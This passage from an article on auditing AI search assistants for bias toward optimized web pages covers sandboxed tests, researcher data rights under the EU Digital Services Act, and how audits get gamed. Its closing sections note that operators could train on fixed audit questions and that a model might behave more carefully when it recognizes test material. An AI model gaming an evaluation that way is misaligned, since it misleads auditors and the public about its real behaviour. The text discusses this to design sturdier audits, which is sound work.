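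Companies already reveal some of this. Chen and Koudas got the queries and the ranked list from OpenAI's interface. Google's interface returned the queries and the sources used, but no ranked list, and they could not replay Perplexity. None of this data includes ranking scores, and rank alone can't show whether a page missed the cut-off narrowly or by a wide margin.

Wen and colleagues want companies to offer sandboxed testing, controlled access for queries, and summary reports on which websites are eligible for retrieval. A sandbox could remove the need to put test pages on the open web. The company would make two copies of part of its index, add the plain page to one and the optimized page to the other, and run the auditor's questions on both. The test would use the real search tool and reranker without showing test pages to customers. The auditor would still have to trust that the sandbox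 matches the live product, but could check this by asking some of the same questions in both.

### Legal access for auditors

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers some rights to such data. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT had become a "very large online search engine" under the Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the added duties. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain what auditors gain:

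- **Article 40(4)** lets vetted researchers request internal data for research on "systemic risks", or on whether the company does enough to reduce them.
- **Article 40(12)** gives other researchers, including those at nonprofits, a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.
- **Independent audits** become compulsory, although they check whether OpenAI meets its duties under the Act and need not test for bias toward optimized pages.

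Candidate lists and ranking scores would fall under the first of these rights. A request has to concern a systemic risk, and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources meets this requirement, since the Act names media pluralism. The same provision mentions consumer protection, which might cover a test about chairs. OpenAI can ask to amend a request that would expose trade secrets, and may well do so for ranking scores.

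It's less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering the retrieval function but not the chat function. A bias test has to cover both, because the search tool finds candidate sources and the model chooses among them. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system", in which case OpenAI would have to include it in its risk assessment.

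Google's search engine came under the Act earlier, so its AI Overviews offer a first test of these rights. In the week the new access rules took effect, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch filed one of the first requests under Article 40(4), asking how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read only the AI Overview. A researcher could use the same procedure to ask about source selection.

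The right doesn't cover every assistant. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports on a September talk by Katrin Weller, who studies access to platform data. The search engines then under the Act were Google, Bing and ChatGPT, each with more than 45 million users in the EU. An auditor who wants to know how Claude or Perplexity ranks pages still depends on the company's voluntary cooperation.

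### When the test becomes a target

Optimizers will read any published audit. A table showing that a confident tone gains seven unearned points alerts the operator to the bias, but it also shows everyone else how to exploit it. Vishwakarma and colleagues turned their own results into a checklist for marketers. Scores for whole pages can be exploited too. Wen and colleagues suggest using GEO-16, which rates pages on sixteen features, and reporting what share of an assistant's citations go to pages above a published cut-off. A GEO firm could then edit its clients' pages until they just pass.

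Operators can also tune their assistants to the test. If it always uses the same 566 questions, a company could train on them. Invented brand names and search results with only two pages are easy to recognize, and a model might behave more carefully when it sees them. An assistant could also get a perfect score by choosing its sources at random, as long as readers had no preference between the versions. An auditor should therefore publish the bias score alongside a measure of answer accuracy, and include some questions where the optimized page is the best source.

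The usual way to keep companies from training on a test is to publish the method but keep the current questions, pages and edits secret. Each round would use new ones, with some edits based on unpublished optimization methods. But secrecy makes an auditor's mistakes harder to catch, which is especially concerning if the auditor sells GEO services or works for the maker of a competing assistant. Releasing each round's full material once the next round begins would let others check the work, and by then companies would gain little from training on the old material.
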